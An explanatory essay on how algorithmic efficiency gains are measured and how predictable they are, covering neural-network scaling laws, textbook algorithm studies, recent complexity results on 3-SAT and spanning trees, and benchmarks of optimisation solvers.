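# How algorithmic efficiency gains are measured, and whether they are predictable

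## Efficiency as the same result with less computation

An algorithm is a procedure that a computer follows to get from an input to a result. Some algorithms need far more computation than others to reach the same result. The algorithmic efficiency gain is the amount of computation an older algorithm needs divided by the amount a more efficient one needs. If an older sorting method makes ten million comparisons and a newer one makes one million, the gain is 10, whether they run on an old laptop or a new one. Researchers have calculated such gains for textbook problems, commercial optimisation software and neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers and are used in image recognition and chatbots.

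Computers do more each year because methods improve, chips get faster and people spend more on hardware. Outsiders have trouble separating these causes because a company that releases a better language model has usually changed its methods and bought more and newer chips. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from the research organisation Epoch AI, treats the causes as three factors to be multiplied: dollars spent, the operations per year that a dollar of hardware buys, and how much each operation achieves under current methods relative to older ones. The hardware figure is based on Nvidia's H100 chip, which costs about $30,000 and performs $10^{15}$ operations a second, or roughly $10^{18}$ operations a year for each dollar. Unlike a faster chip, a better method also makes hardware already in use more productive.

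### Operations, training and results

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP here is a count of operations, whereas FLOPS often means operations per second, as *Parallel Optimization* (2026) defines it. Writers in this field mix the two up fairly often. An H100 chip at full speed would perform $10^{18}$ FLOP in about 17 minutes. A slower chip would take longer to perform the same number of operations, so researchers who want to isolate the effect of methods count operations instead of minutes or dollars.

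A neural network uses computation in two phases. Training, which adjusts the network's internal numbers, happens once. Each later use of the finished model, called inference, takes a much smaller amount of computation. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, counted training operations because they cared more about which systems people could build than about the cost of running them. They found that the training efficiency of image classifiers doubled every 16 months. Another widely quoted figure is a 280-fold fall, between late 2022 and late 2024, in the cost of using a model that matches GPT-3.5 on a standard knowledge test. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites both figures and warns against comparing them, since one is about training on a vision task and the other is about the cost of use.

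The "result" also needs a measure, and for language models researchers often use the loss, which is the model's error in predicting text. The model gives a probability to every possible next word fragment, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next. A loss of 5.3 means that this probability was typically about 0.5 per cent, and a loss of 1.9 means that it was about 15 per cent. No model can reach a loss of zero, because text is not perfectly predictable. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) put the lowest achievable loss at about 1.9 for the web pages they used.

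The alternative is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score. Scores are easier to care about than loss, but harder to do arithmetic with. Hernandez and Brown point out that a rise from 94.99 to 99.99 per cent accuracy is far more impressive than one from 89 to 94. The first divides the number of errors by about 500, while the second roughly halves it. Benchmarks also stop showing differences between models at either end of their range. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that GPT-2 and its much less capable predecessor, GPT, would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

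The link between computation and results is the scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to a series of models of different sizes. In its plainest form the error falls as a power of compute:

$$E = A \cdot C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $E$ is the error (for loss, the reducible part above the floor), $C$ is the training compute in FLOP, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. The exponent $\alpha$ is usually small. Gundlach and colleagues found a value of 0.093 for a small Transformer, the type of model behind current chatbots. At that value, ten times the compute removes about 19 per cent of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 1,700 times the compute.

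### Two measures of one improvement

Suppose a new method replaces an old one on an image-labelling test. The invented numbers below follow a scaling law with $\alpha$ of about 0.16, so each fourfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the errors.

| Training compute ($10^{18}$ FLOP) | Error rate, old method | Error rate, new method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| 4 | 40.0% | 32.0% |
| 16 | 32.0% | 25.6% |
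| 64 | 25.6% | 20.5% |

One way to measure the improvement is to fix the result and compare the compute. Reaching an error rate of 32 per cent takes 16 units of compute with the old method and 4 with the new, so the efficiency gain is a factor of 4. The other way is to fix the compute and compare the results. With 16 units, the new method lowers the error rate from 32 to 25.6 per cent, a drop of 6.4 percentage points.

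Both statements are true of the same change, but "a quarter of the compute" sounds much more dramatic than "6.4 points". The efficiency gain is 4 at every level of error that both methods reach, while the gain in points shrinks from 10 at the smallest budget in the table to about 5 at the largest. The efficiency gain seems so large by comparison because the exponent is small. When error falls slowly with compute, matching even a modest improvement takes much more compute, and the smaller the exponent, the larger the efficiency gain for the same improvement.

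Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability, on which the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then modelled capability as $k \log F + b$, where $F$ is training compute, $k$ is the benefit from more compute and $b$ is the quality of the methods. With compute fixed, better methods added about 0.3 units a year, a bit under a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. With capability fixed, the same improvement cut the compute needed by a factor of about 6 each year, because $k$ was about 0.168 and $e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$. This conversion depends heavily on $k$, which they could estimate from only three families of models. Depending on the family, the yearly rise in $b$ ranged from 0.26 to 0.40, a fairly small difference, but the yearly efficiency gain ranged from 4 to 20 times.

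### Shifting the curve

Each method is a rising line on a graph of performance against compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. A better method moves the line to the left because it needs less compute to reach every level of performance. Researchers call the length of that shift the compute-equivalent gain.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes how to calculate an improvement's compute-equivalent gain. Researchers measure the performance of a model trained with compute $C$ by the old method, then measure it again with the improvement applied at the same $C$. They estimate the compute $C'$ that the old method would need to match the better performance, and divide $C'$ by $C$. In the invented table, the improvement takes a run of 16 units from 32.0 to 25.6 per cent. The old method needs 64 units to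 reach 25.6 per cent, so the compute-equivalent gain is 64/16, or 4.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. With a gain of 4, a run that uses 16 units with the new method has an effective compute of 64 old-method units. This measure lets analysts put bigger budgets and better methods on one scale. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, estimates that raw compute in notable training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year, while effective compute grows more than 10-fold, counting only the main phase of training.

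A single multiplier of this kind holds at every compute budget only if the old and new lines are parallel, as a pair of sketches in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter shows. If the new line is steeper, the horizontal distance between them widens as compute grows, so the gain depends on the budget. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define the gain as a function $f(C)$, such that the new method with compute $C/f(C)$ matches the old method with compute $C$. In the table, $f(C)$ is 4 everywhere. For a scale-dependent improvement (called *compute-dependent* in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025)), $f(C)$ varies, so anyone who quotes one value has to say which compute budget it applies to.

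Many analysts have nonetheless used a single multiplier, because they cannot observe the quality of methods directly. They attribute to better methods any improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain, much as economists infer productivity from the output that labour and capital don't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) writes this convention as capability = $A \times T$, where $T$ is training compute, and rejects it based on experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. It offers an extreme alternative, capability = $\min(A, T) \times T$. Under that formula, a further rise in $A$ does nothing for a developer whose compute $T$ is below $A$.

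### Rates per year

Studies report speed sometimes as a halving time, the number of months in which the compute for a fixed result falls by half, and sometimes as a factor per year. A halving time of $h$ months equals a factor of $2^{12/h}$ a year. (A doubling time for efficiency or for effective compute at a fixed budget is the same quantity under another name.)

| Halving time | Factor per year | Factor over ten years |
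|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.41 | 32 |
| 16 months | 1.68 | 181 |
| 9 months | 2.52 | about 10,300 |
| 8 months | 2.83 | about 32,800 |

Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time is for image classifiers. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gives about 9 months for the same field, using a statistical method. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives 8.4 months for text, which people commonly round to 8. Over ten years, that rounding raises the total gain from a factor of about 20,000 to nearly 33,000, so ten-year totals are a poor way to compare studies.

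The row for 24 months is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. It is the usual benchmark for hardware, and all three estimates for neural networks are faster. It also helps to roughly separate the sources of past growth in compute. Hernandez and Brown put the increase in compute for the largest AI training runs between 2012 and 2018 at 300,000-fold. Moore's law accounts for a factor of about 8 over those six years, which leaves a factor of nearly 40,000 for larger budgets and better ways of running many chips in parallel. They multiplied the 300,000 by an efficiency gain of 25 to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They reasonably called this estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper, since the 25 comes from a single image-recognition task and they applied it to game-playing and language systems too.

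### Four choices behind every figure

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that published rates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. They differ partly because data are scarce, and partly because researchers must make four choices before measuring an efficiency gain and have made them differently.

The measured gain depends on which task and what level of performance are held fixed. Davidson and colleagues studied InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained further on human examples and preferences. They estimated that the extra training gave a compute-equivalent gain of more than 3,900 for following instructions and more than 130 on some other language tests, but found no gain on many more. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* reproduces a graph for image classifiers in which the halving time varies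 about tenfold with the accuracy required. Holding fixed a capability that some model has already reached measures only catch-up progress, which can run at a different speed from frontier progress, the improvement in the best that any model can do.

If the lines are not parallel, the efficiency gain depends on scale, so a gain measured in small experiments may not hold for a large training run. The gain can also depend on the direction of the comparison. One factor is how much more compute the methods of 2020 would need to match a 2024 model, and the other is how much less the methods of 2024 would need to match a 2020 model. The two factors are equal if the lines are parallel but can differ otherwise, and people often quote one as if it were the other.

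The measured efficiency gain depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of models that share one modern design and differ only in their growing compute. Measured against the LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modelling before the Transformer, the gain grows by about 63 per cent a year, even though nothing new has been invented. Measured against a plain Transformer, the gain for the same models stays at a factor of 2, so its growth rate is zero.

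Gundlach and colleagues define the algorithm as everything except compute, from the design of the network to the balance between its size and its training data. Other researchers include data quality and call the result software progress. Counting operations misses some improvements, such as code that keeps a chip busier without changing the arithmetic. Other improvements depend on compute that the count leaves out. DistilBERT, a small language model, learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT, and kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities for about 3 per cent of the training compute. That is a gain of more than 30-fold if an analyst counts only DistilBERT's training, but the gain disappears once the compute used to train BERT is included.

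## Textbook algorithms compared by the size of the problem

Measuring gains on textbook computer science problems requires fewer of these choices. A list is either sorted or it isn't, so researchers don't have to pick a benchmark score to hold fixed, and no training data is involved. They still have to choose the size of the problem, which can change the measured gain by a factor of thousands.

Before 2021, claims about progress on such problems mostly rested on a few examples. In 2010, a council of scientists that advises the US president wrote that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) traced this claim to data on one kind of program, the linear solver, and set out to check it across computer science.

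### Building the sample

Sherry and Thompson compared the courses of 20 leading universities, picked 11 subfields that most of them teach, and took one widely used textbook per subfield for each decade since the 1960s. Some subfields had no textbooks in the early decades, which left 57 books. Each problem discussed in these books defined an algorithm family, meaning all the algorithms that solve that problem. Merge sort and bubble sort, for example, are two of the 18 algorithms in the family for sorting by comparisons. Sherry and Thompson then searched journals, theses and online sources for later algorithms, which added more than 1,137 research papers. They ended up with 113 families with about eight algorithms each.

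They counted only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, and judged each by its worst case, the most steps it takes on any input of a given size. This is usually written in big-O notation. An algorithm runs in $O(n^2)$ time if, for large inputs of size $n$, it takes at most some fixed multiple of $n^2$ steps. The notation drops the multiple and any smaller terms, so $0.5(n^2+n)$ steps is written as $O(n^2)$.

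An algorithm counted as an improvement only if it had a better big-O running time than every earlier algorithm in its family. Saving memory or splitting the same work among many processors didn't count. Few algorithms qualified, and the average family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

### From a running time to a yearly rate

To get a rate, Sherry and Thompson chose a problem size $n$, divided the older algorithm's steps by the newer one's, and spread the gain over the $t$ years in question:

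$$\text{yearly improvement} = \left(\frac{\text{Operations}_{\text{old}}(n)}{\text{Operations}_{\text{new}}(n)}\right)^{1/t} - 1$$

Suppose an $n \log n$ method replaces an $n^2$ method, with the logarithm to base 2, and the gain is spread over 40 years.

| Problem size | Steps, old method | Steps, new method | Efficiency gain | Rate over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10^6$ | $10^4$ | 100 | 12% a year |
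| 1 million | $10^{12}$ | $2 \times 10^7$ | 50,000 | 31% a year |
| 1 billion | $10^{18}$ | $3 \times 10^{10}$ | 33 million | 54% a year |

The discovery is the same in every row, so a yearly rate of improvement for an algorithm means nothing without a problem size. In terms of compute-equivalent gains, nearly every big-O improvement is scale-dependent. The effect is just as strong in real algorithm families. For nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one, the gain rises from 15-fold at a size of 100 to about 4 million-fold at a size of 100 million.

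The formula also doesn't show when the gains arrived. The maximum subarray problem is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. Ulf Grenander posed it in 1977 with an $O(n^3)$ method and soon found an $O(n^2)$ one. Michael Shamos got to $O(n \log n)$, and by 1982 Jay Kadane had reached $O(n)$. For a list of a million numbers, the total gain is $10^{12}$. Spread over the years from 1977 to 2019, that is 93 per cent a year, but the whole gain came in the first five years.

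Sherry and Thompson note that hardware improves smoothly, while algorithms typically improve in large, infrequent jumps. They calculated that from 1940 to 2019, an algorithm family with a running time of $O(n^3)$ had a 1.55 per cent chance each year of moving to $O(n^2)$. At that rate, the average wait would be about 65 years.

### Half the families barely moved

Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement, even on large problems. At the other extreme, 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year. These families started with an exponential algorithm, whose number of steps multiplies by a constant each time the input grows by one, and later got a polynomial one, whose number of steps grows only as a fixed power of $n$. At $n = 100$, an algorithm that takes $2^n$ steps needs about $10^{30}$ of them, which would take an H100 chip about 40 million years, while a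 cubic algorithm needs a million steps. Algorithms for building the best possible binary search tree, a structure for looking things up quickly, went from exponential to cubic to $O(n \log n)$ in 1971 alone.

Sherry and Thompson compared algorithms with hardware using the average growth from 1978 to 2017 in scores on SPECInt, a standard test of processor speed. They could compute rates for 110 of the 113 families.

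| Problem size | Families that beat hardware | Median family's rate | Equivalent halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% a year | 12 years |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% a year | 5 years |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% a year | 2.8 years |

The median algorithm family improved faster than hardware only at problem sizes above about a trillion. The council's claim therefore holds for a large minority of algorithms on big problems, but is wrong for most algorithms on small ones. The median family also improved far more slowly than image classifiers, for which Hernandez and Brown found a 16-month halving time. However, these percentages weight every family equally, regardless of how much software depends on it.

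Progress also slowed, with researchers improving 34 per cent of the known families in the 1970s and smaller shares in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some families had reached their mathematical limit, that the easy discoveries had already been made, or that researchers had turned to approximate methods. Their sample excludes approximate methods, which is a serious omission for some problems. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) finds enormous gains for the Travelling Salesman Problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, when an answer within a known margin of the best is acceptable. The gains come from moving from exact methods that take exponential time to the first approximate method that takes polynomial time. A delivery company that can accept a slightly longer route has therefore seen much more progress than a table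 of exact algorithms would suggest.

### Gains on paper and gains in use

Big-O notation drops constant factors, which can affect which algorithm is faster. An algorithm that takes $1{,}000\,n$ steps is slower than one that takes $n^2$ on every input below a size of 1,000. Only 11 per cent of the papers Sherry and Thompson studied gave a full count of steps, so they reconstructed counts from the published pseudocode. They managed this for the first and last algorithms in 65 per cent of algorithm families. At an input size of 1 million, the gains were nearly identical with and without constants.

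This check is reassuring for a typical textbook algorithm but weaker for the most intricate ones, because their constants are the hardest to work out and the most likely to be huge.

Matrix multiplication is the standard example. The Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 and its successors have running times with lower exponents than the methods in everyday use, but as far as Sherry and Thompson could tell, nobody has implemented them.

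Computer scientists call an algorithm galactic if it is faster only on inputs larger than anyone will use. Bill Gasarch describes two recent examples in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the standard method takes $O(n^2)$ time. In October 2026 Anthropic found an $O(n^{1.9992})$ algorithm, along with a similarly slight improvement for shortest paths in a network. Ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM algorithm is about 1 per cent faster on a million numbers, and a list would need $2^{1250}$ numbers for it to be twice as fast.

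Worst-case comparisons can also mislead because the worst cases may rarely occur. Quicksort takes $O(n^2)$ steps on its worst inputs, while the older merge sort takes $O(n \log n)$ on every input. Quicksort was therefore no advance by the worst-case standard, but programmers adopted it widely because it is fast on most lists.

Sherry and Thompson also scored any move from one exponential algorithm to another as zero improvement. At a problem size of 1 billion, going from $2^{2n}$ steps to $2^n$ enormously reduces the number of steps, but both algorithms are too slow to use. This scoring is sensible at their three sizes, though it can miss real gains on smaller problems.

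### Lower bounds

A lower bound is a proof that every algorithm of some kind needs at least a certain number of steps, so it limits how much more efficient those algorithms can become. For example, Kadane's method finds the maximum subarray in $O(n)$ steps. Any algorithm for this problem has to read all $n$ numbers, so future algorithms can improve on Kadane's method by at most a constant factor.

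A list of $n$ different items can be in $n!$ possible orders, and in the worst case a comparison between two items rules out at most half of the remaining orders. Sorting by comparisons therefore takes at least $\log_2(n!)$ of them in the worst case, which is about 8,530 for 1,000 items. Merge sort needs at most 8,977, so no later comparison-based method can reduce the worst-case number by more than about 5 per cent.

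But a lower bound applies only to algorithms that use the operations it allows. Counting sort, which tallies how often each value occurs instead of comparing items, runs in linear time when the range of values is small enough. A 2026 bound on matrix multiplication has a similar restriction. *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Gasarch, Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that the best exponent for multiplying $n \times n$ matrices fell from about 2.371 in August to 2.25 in October. In November, OpenAI proved that any circuit built from additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions needs at least $n^{2.25}/2$ multiplications or divisions. No such proof exists for circuits that work on individual bits, so a faster method using those circuits remains possible.

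For many other problems, researchers had only conditional lower bounds, which hold if some unproved conjecture is true. One of the most important of these conjectures was disproved in October 2026.

### A sub-exponential algorithm for 3-SAT

The 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true or false for each of $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every combination takes $2^n$ steps. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes an early improvement, the Monien–Speckenmeyer algorithm of 1985, which takes roughly $1.618^n$ steps. By August 2026 the record was about $1.307^n$, for an algorithm that makes random choices. At 100 variables, ignoring smaller factors, the number of steps fell from $8 \times 10^{20}$ to $4 \times 10^{11}$, an efficiency gain of about 68 per cent a year. Under Sherry and Thompson's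 rule, these gains would count as no improvement.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that this sort of progress could never escape the exponential. There was supposed to be some constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs $2^{cn}$ steps. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it independently. Lance Fortnow gives OpenAI's bound in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, the algorithm takes

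$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps. The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, so the running time eventually drops below $2^{cn}$ for every positive $c$.

The new algorithm disproves both the hypothesis and a stronger version of it. Researchers had used these to argue that known algorithms for many other problems, such as finding a group of $k$ people in a network who all know each other, were close to the best possible. Those arguments no longer work, although, as Fortnow points out, their conclusions may still be true. The algorithm doesn't give a faster way to solve the Travelling Salesman Problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. It also doesn't settle whether 3-SAT has a polynomial algorithm.

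The new algorithm changes nothing in practice. Using the paper's own settings, Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every combination on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large. Part of the reason is the bound itself, which beats $1.307^n$ only above about $2^{560}$ variables, even with a hidden constant of 1 and logarithms to base 2. Practical SAT solvers use a different method, and Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat it.

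Nobody could have predicted from the earlier record when the result would come. Forty years of work had lowered the base of the exponential without removing the exponential, and extending the trend in those bases would have given another small reduction. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a web page on the record last checked on 10 August 2026, lists the hypothesis as the obstacle to any sub-exponential algorithm. About two years earlier, Gasarch had written that the hypothesis was widely believed, and he believed it too.

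### Spanning trees in linear time

A minimum spanning tree connects every point in a network with the lowest total link weight. The earliest algorithm cited in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026) is Otakar Borůvka's from 1926, which takes $O(m \log n)$ time for $m$ links and $n$ points. An $O(m \log\log n)$ algorithm followed in the 1970s. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle replaced the logarithms with the inverse Ackermann function, which grows so slowly that it stays at 4 or below for any network anyone could build. Algorithms that make random choices could already run in linear time, $O(m)$. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (November 2026), achieved linear time without randomness.

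The theoretical question is now settled, since any algorithm has to look at every link at least once. The practical gain is almost certainly negligible, because removing Chazelle's extra factor saves at most a factor of 4 before constants, which could easily cancel the saving. The whole century of progress also looks modest by Sherry and Thompson's formula. For a network of a million points, the gain from Borůvka's method to linear time is about 20-fold, or 3.5 per cent a year counted from 1940.

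In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a minimum spanning tree algorithm and proved that it is as fast, up to a constant factor, as any deterministic method that only compares edge costs. They could not determine how fast that was. If the new linear-time algorithm also only compares costs, as the classic form of the problem requires, then Pettie and Ramachandran's algorithm runs in linear time too.

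The earlier record was a better guide to the result here than it was for 3-SAT, because linear time was the obvious target and Chazelle had come very close to it. But the record could not be used to predict when linear time would be reached. Chazelle's bound had stood for 26 years and could have stood much longer. The timing probably owes more to new tools than to the problem's history. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported that the three researchers credited an AI model with the main ideas. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also attributes its core algorithm to an internal model that worked without human input. After OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in October, Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, judged that, if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in a day than in the previous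 three decades. A yearly rate fitted to those decades would not have predicted such an advance.

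## Optimisation and logic solvers run on old and new machines

Researchers can count the steps of a textbook algorithm on paper, but the software that airlines and refineries use for planning combines dozens of methods, and nobody can work out in advance how many steps it will take. Researchers time it instead, although the running time also depends on the computer.

The cleanest way to separate the two is a crossed design, in which researchers run old and new software on both an old and a new computer, using the same problems. These times are invented:

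| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 10,000 s | 500 s |
| New software | 200 s | 10 s |

Each row shows a hardware gain of 20 and each column shows an algorithmic efficiency gain of 50, so the new software on the new computer is 1,000 times faster than the old software on the old computer.

Real results are rarely this simple. Suppose the new software needs more memory than the old computer has, and takes 400 seconds there instead of 200. The software gain is now 25 on the old computer and 50 on the new one, and the hardware gain is 20 for the old software and 40 for the new. The total gain is still 1,000, but an analyst can split it into a hardware gain of 20 and a software gain of 50, or a hardware gain of 40 and a software gain of 25. Both splits are valid. This choice doesn't arise in most studies because they measure only two or three of the four combinations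 of software and computer.

### What optimisation solvers do

A linear program is the problem of finding the plan with the lowest cost or highest profit, where the cost or profit and all the limits on the plan are expressed as weighted sums of its quantities. A refinery might use one to decide how many barrels of each fuel to make. George Dantzig's simplex method of 1947 solves such problems by moving from one corner of the set of allowed plans to a better neighbouring corner until none is better. An early test, finding the cheapest adequate diet from 77 foods, took 120 person-days, according to *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012).

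A mixed-integer program also requires some quantities to be whole numbers, which lets it represent yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to close a coal mine. Solvers start by ignoring this requirement. If the resulting plan calls for 3.5 ships, the solver splits the problem into two branches, one with at most 3 ships and one with at least 4, and treats each the same way. It drops any branch that can't beat the best whole-number plan found so far. The number of branches can grow exponentially, and much of the progress has come from creating fewer of them. Cutting planes, for example, are extra limits that rule out fractional plans without ruling out any whole-number ones.

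### The 43-million-fold example

In *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), the US president's science advisers claimed that algorithms had improved faster than processors. They based this on an example from Martin Grötschel, an optimisation expert in Berlin. A production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and linear programming software of 1988 took about a minute in 2003. They attributed this 43-million-fold improvement to processors that were 1,000 times faster and algorithms that were 43,000 times faster.

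The 82-year figure was apparently calculated rather than timed. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) describes what appears to be the same model, with 1,584,000 variables and 401,640 constraints. On one Pentium 4 computer, the 1988 version of the commercial solver CPLEX took 29.8 days and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, a speedup of about 43,500 times. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 to account for slower hardware gives 82 years. The software speedup was measured, but only on the newer computer.

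One model can't represent the whole field, especially one chosen for a talk. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, thinks it very likely that Grötschel chose this example to show a large speed-up. Bixby's tests found an average software gain of about 3,300-fold across many linear programs from 1988 to 2004, a thirteenth of the gain on the planning model. That is still twice the 1,600-fold gain he gives for machines over the same years. The advisers were therefore right about linear programming, but their example greatly exaggerated the margin.

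The planning model also shows that big-O comparisons can miss large gains. All three CPLEX versions that Bixby timed on it used Dantzig's simplex method, and better implementation produced a 43,500-fold gain. Sherry and Thompson's rule would not count this as an improvement, because it counts only better big-O running times.

### Twelve versions of one solver

Robert Bixby co-founded the companies behind CPLEX and its rival Gurobi. In late 2007 he ran all twelve CPLEX versions that could handle mixed-integer programs, dating from 1991 to 2007, on identical machines. He tested them on 1,892 models from industry and academia, with a limit of 30,000 seconds per run. He compared each version with the next on every model that at least one of the two could solve, then took the geometric mean of the time ratios, which limits the influence of a few enormous speed-ups. Multiplying the eleven means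 gave a total speed-up of more than 29,000 times.

The time limit makes this figure hard to interpret. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which Andrea Lodi compared the 1991 and 2007 versions. On 1,734 models, the mean speedup was only 68 times. Within 30,000 seconds, the 1991 version could solve just 15 per cent of a slightly larger set, against 67 per cent for the 2007 version. If a model would take the old version a year and takes the new one ten seconds, the true speedup is about 3 million times, but if the old version is stopped at 30,000 seconds, the measured speedup is only 3,000 times.

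Comparing neighbouring versions mostly avoids this problem, because they can solve many of the same models. But the set of models changes at each step, with harder ones added as the solvers improve. The figure of 29,000 therefore comes from multiplying gains on different models, and nobody has measured a gain of that size on one fixed set. Bixby calls it a projection. The direct figure of 68 is too low because it understates the gain on every model that the old version failed to finish.

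Hernandez and Brown point out that Bixby was running Gurobi and had an incentive to show a lot of progress. They also think the time limit made his overall estimate conservative, because it made the older versions look better than they were.

Bixby's history suggests that forecasters can underestimate or overestimate future gains. In the mid-1980s, people in the field thought that linear programming software had improved about as far as it could, but it then became thousands of times faster. By 2012, Bixby was reporting essentially no improvement in the standard linear programming algorithms since 2004.

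Mixed-integer software had its biggest speedup in 1998, when a new version of CPLEX ran more than ten times as fast as the previous one. Theorists had published most of the ideas behind this speedup over some thirty years, but commercial developers had used almost none of them until Bixby's team set out to include as many as possible. A forecaster would not have predicted the speedup from earlier CPLEX releases alone, but might have done so by also reading the theoretical journals.

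In his 2015 slides, Bixby added the gains from Gurobi, whose first version was about as fast as the last CPLEX version he had tested. This brought the total software speedup since 1991 to a factor of 1.1 million, or 1.8 a year, which halves solving time about every 14 months. He said current software on a 1991 machine would be about 400 times faster than 1991 software on a current machine, which implies that machines had become roughly 2,750 times faster.

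### Solvers from 2001 and 2020

Estimates of the total progress on mixed-integer programs vary widely. Mittelmann's *Benchmarking Optimization Software* cites a trillion-fold historical speed-up. Koch and colleagues, in the most careful study described here, found a speed-up of about 1,000-fold over two decades.

For each problem, they compared the fastest time by any of the leading old solvers, from 2000 to 2003, with the fastest time by any of the leading new ones, mostly from 2019 and 2020. They ran all the solvers on the same modern desktop computer. They could not test the new solvers on an old computer because current versions don't run on 32-bit machines.

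To measure the hardware gain, they looked for software that had not changed. One part of CPLEX, which solves network flow problems, takes exactly the same number of steps in the 2000 and 2019 versions. Koch and colleagues ran it on 16 problems:

| | 870 MHz Pentium III | Modern desktop |
|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 7.0 (2000) | 1,146 s | 55.6 s |
| CPLEX 12.10 (2019) | – | 55.8 s |

The hardware gain here is about 20, and there is no software gain because the code is unchanged. A second test with another algorithm gave an average hardware gain of 21, with a range from 16 to nearly 47 depending on the problem. The gain also depends on how busy the modern chip is. When its other cores were in use, the network code took 121 seconds, which halves its hardware gain.

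On problems that both teams could solve within a day, better algorithms made solving about 9 times faster for linear programs and 50 times faster for mixed-integer ones. These are gains of roughly 12 and 22 per cent a year, far below Bixby's 80 per cent. Some of the difference arises because the period starts after the jump of 1998. Koch and colleagues also left out every problem that the old solvers couldn't finish, and the gains were probably largest on those.

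The old solvers failed on 149 of the 240 benchmark problems in the 2017 edition of MIPLIB, the standard public library of mixed-integer problems, even with 24 hours on the modern computer. The new solvers typically solved these in 104 seconds. Koch and colleagues reject the ratio of the two times, about 830, as a speed-up because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have taken.

They also calculated what would happen if an analyst put all the problems into one average anyway. The result depends on the time limit and on the time that the analyst assigns to an unfinished run:

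| Time assigned to an unfinished run | "Speed-up" with a 1-hour limit | "Speed-up" with a 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| The limit itself | 37 | 335 |
| 10 times the limit | 226 | 1,647 |
| 100 times the limit | 1,374 | 8,125 |

The software and the problems are the same in all six cells, so an analyst could choose a method that gives 40 or one that gives 8,000, and describe it honestly. It is better to report two numbers, as Koch and colleagues do: a factor of 50 on the problems that both teams solved, and the 62 per cent of problems that only the new team solved.

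Even the factor of 50 hides wide variation between problems. In a small test of old solvers on the Pentium III against new solvers on the modern desktop, one problem ran 33 times faster, while another went from more than 32 hours to under 3 seconds, a factor of nearly 44,000. A company can't learn much from the average about the speedup on its own scheduling problem.

The choice of problems affects the average too. Koch and colleagues dropped problems that both teams solved almost instantly, and dropping more of the easy ones would have raised the measured gain. Problems also tend to enter a library because somebody found them hard, which leaves room for improvement. But people who build models avoid formulations that current solvers can't handle, so libraries contain too few of the problems on which solvers still fail.

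Developers can also tune their solvers to the public test problems. Koch and colleagues report considerable tuning to the 2010 and 2017 editions of MIPLIB, which probably makes the new solvers look better than they would on a customer's problem that the developers hadn't seen.

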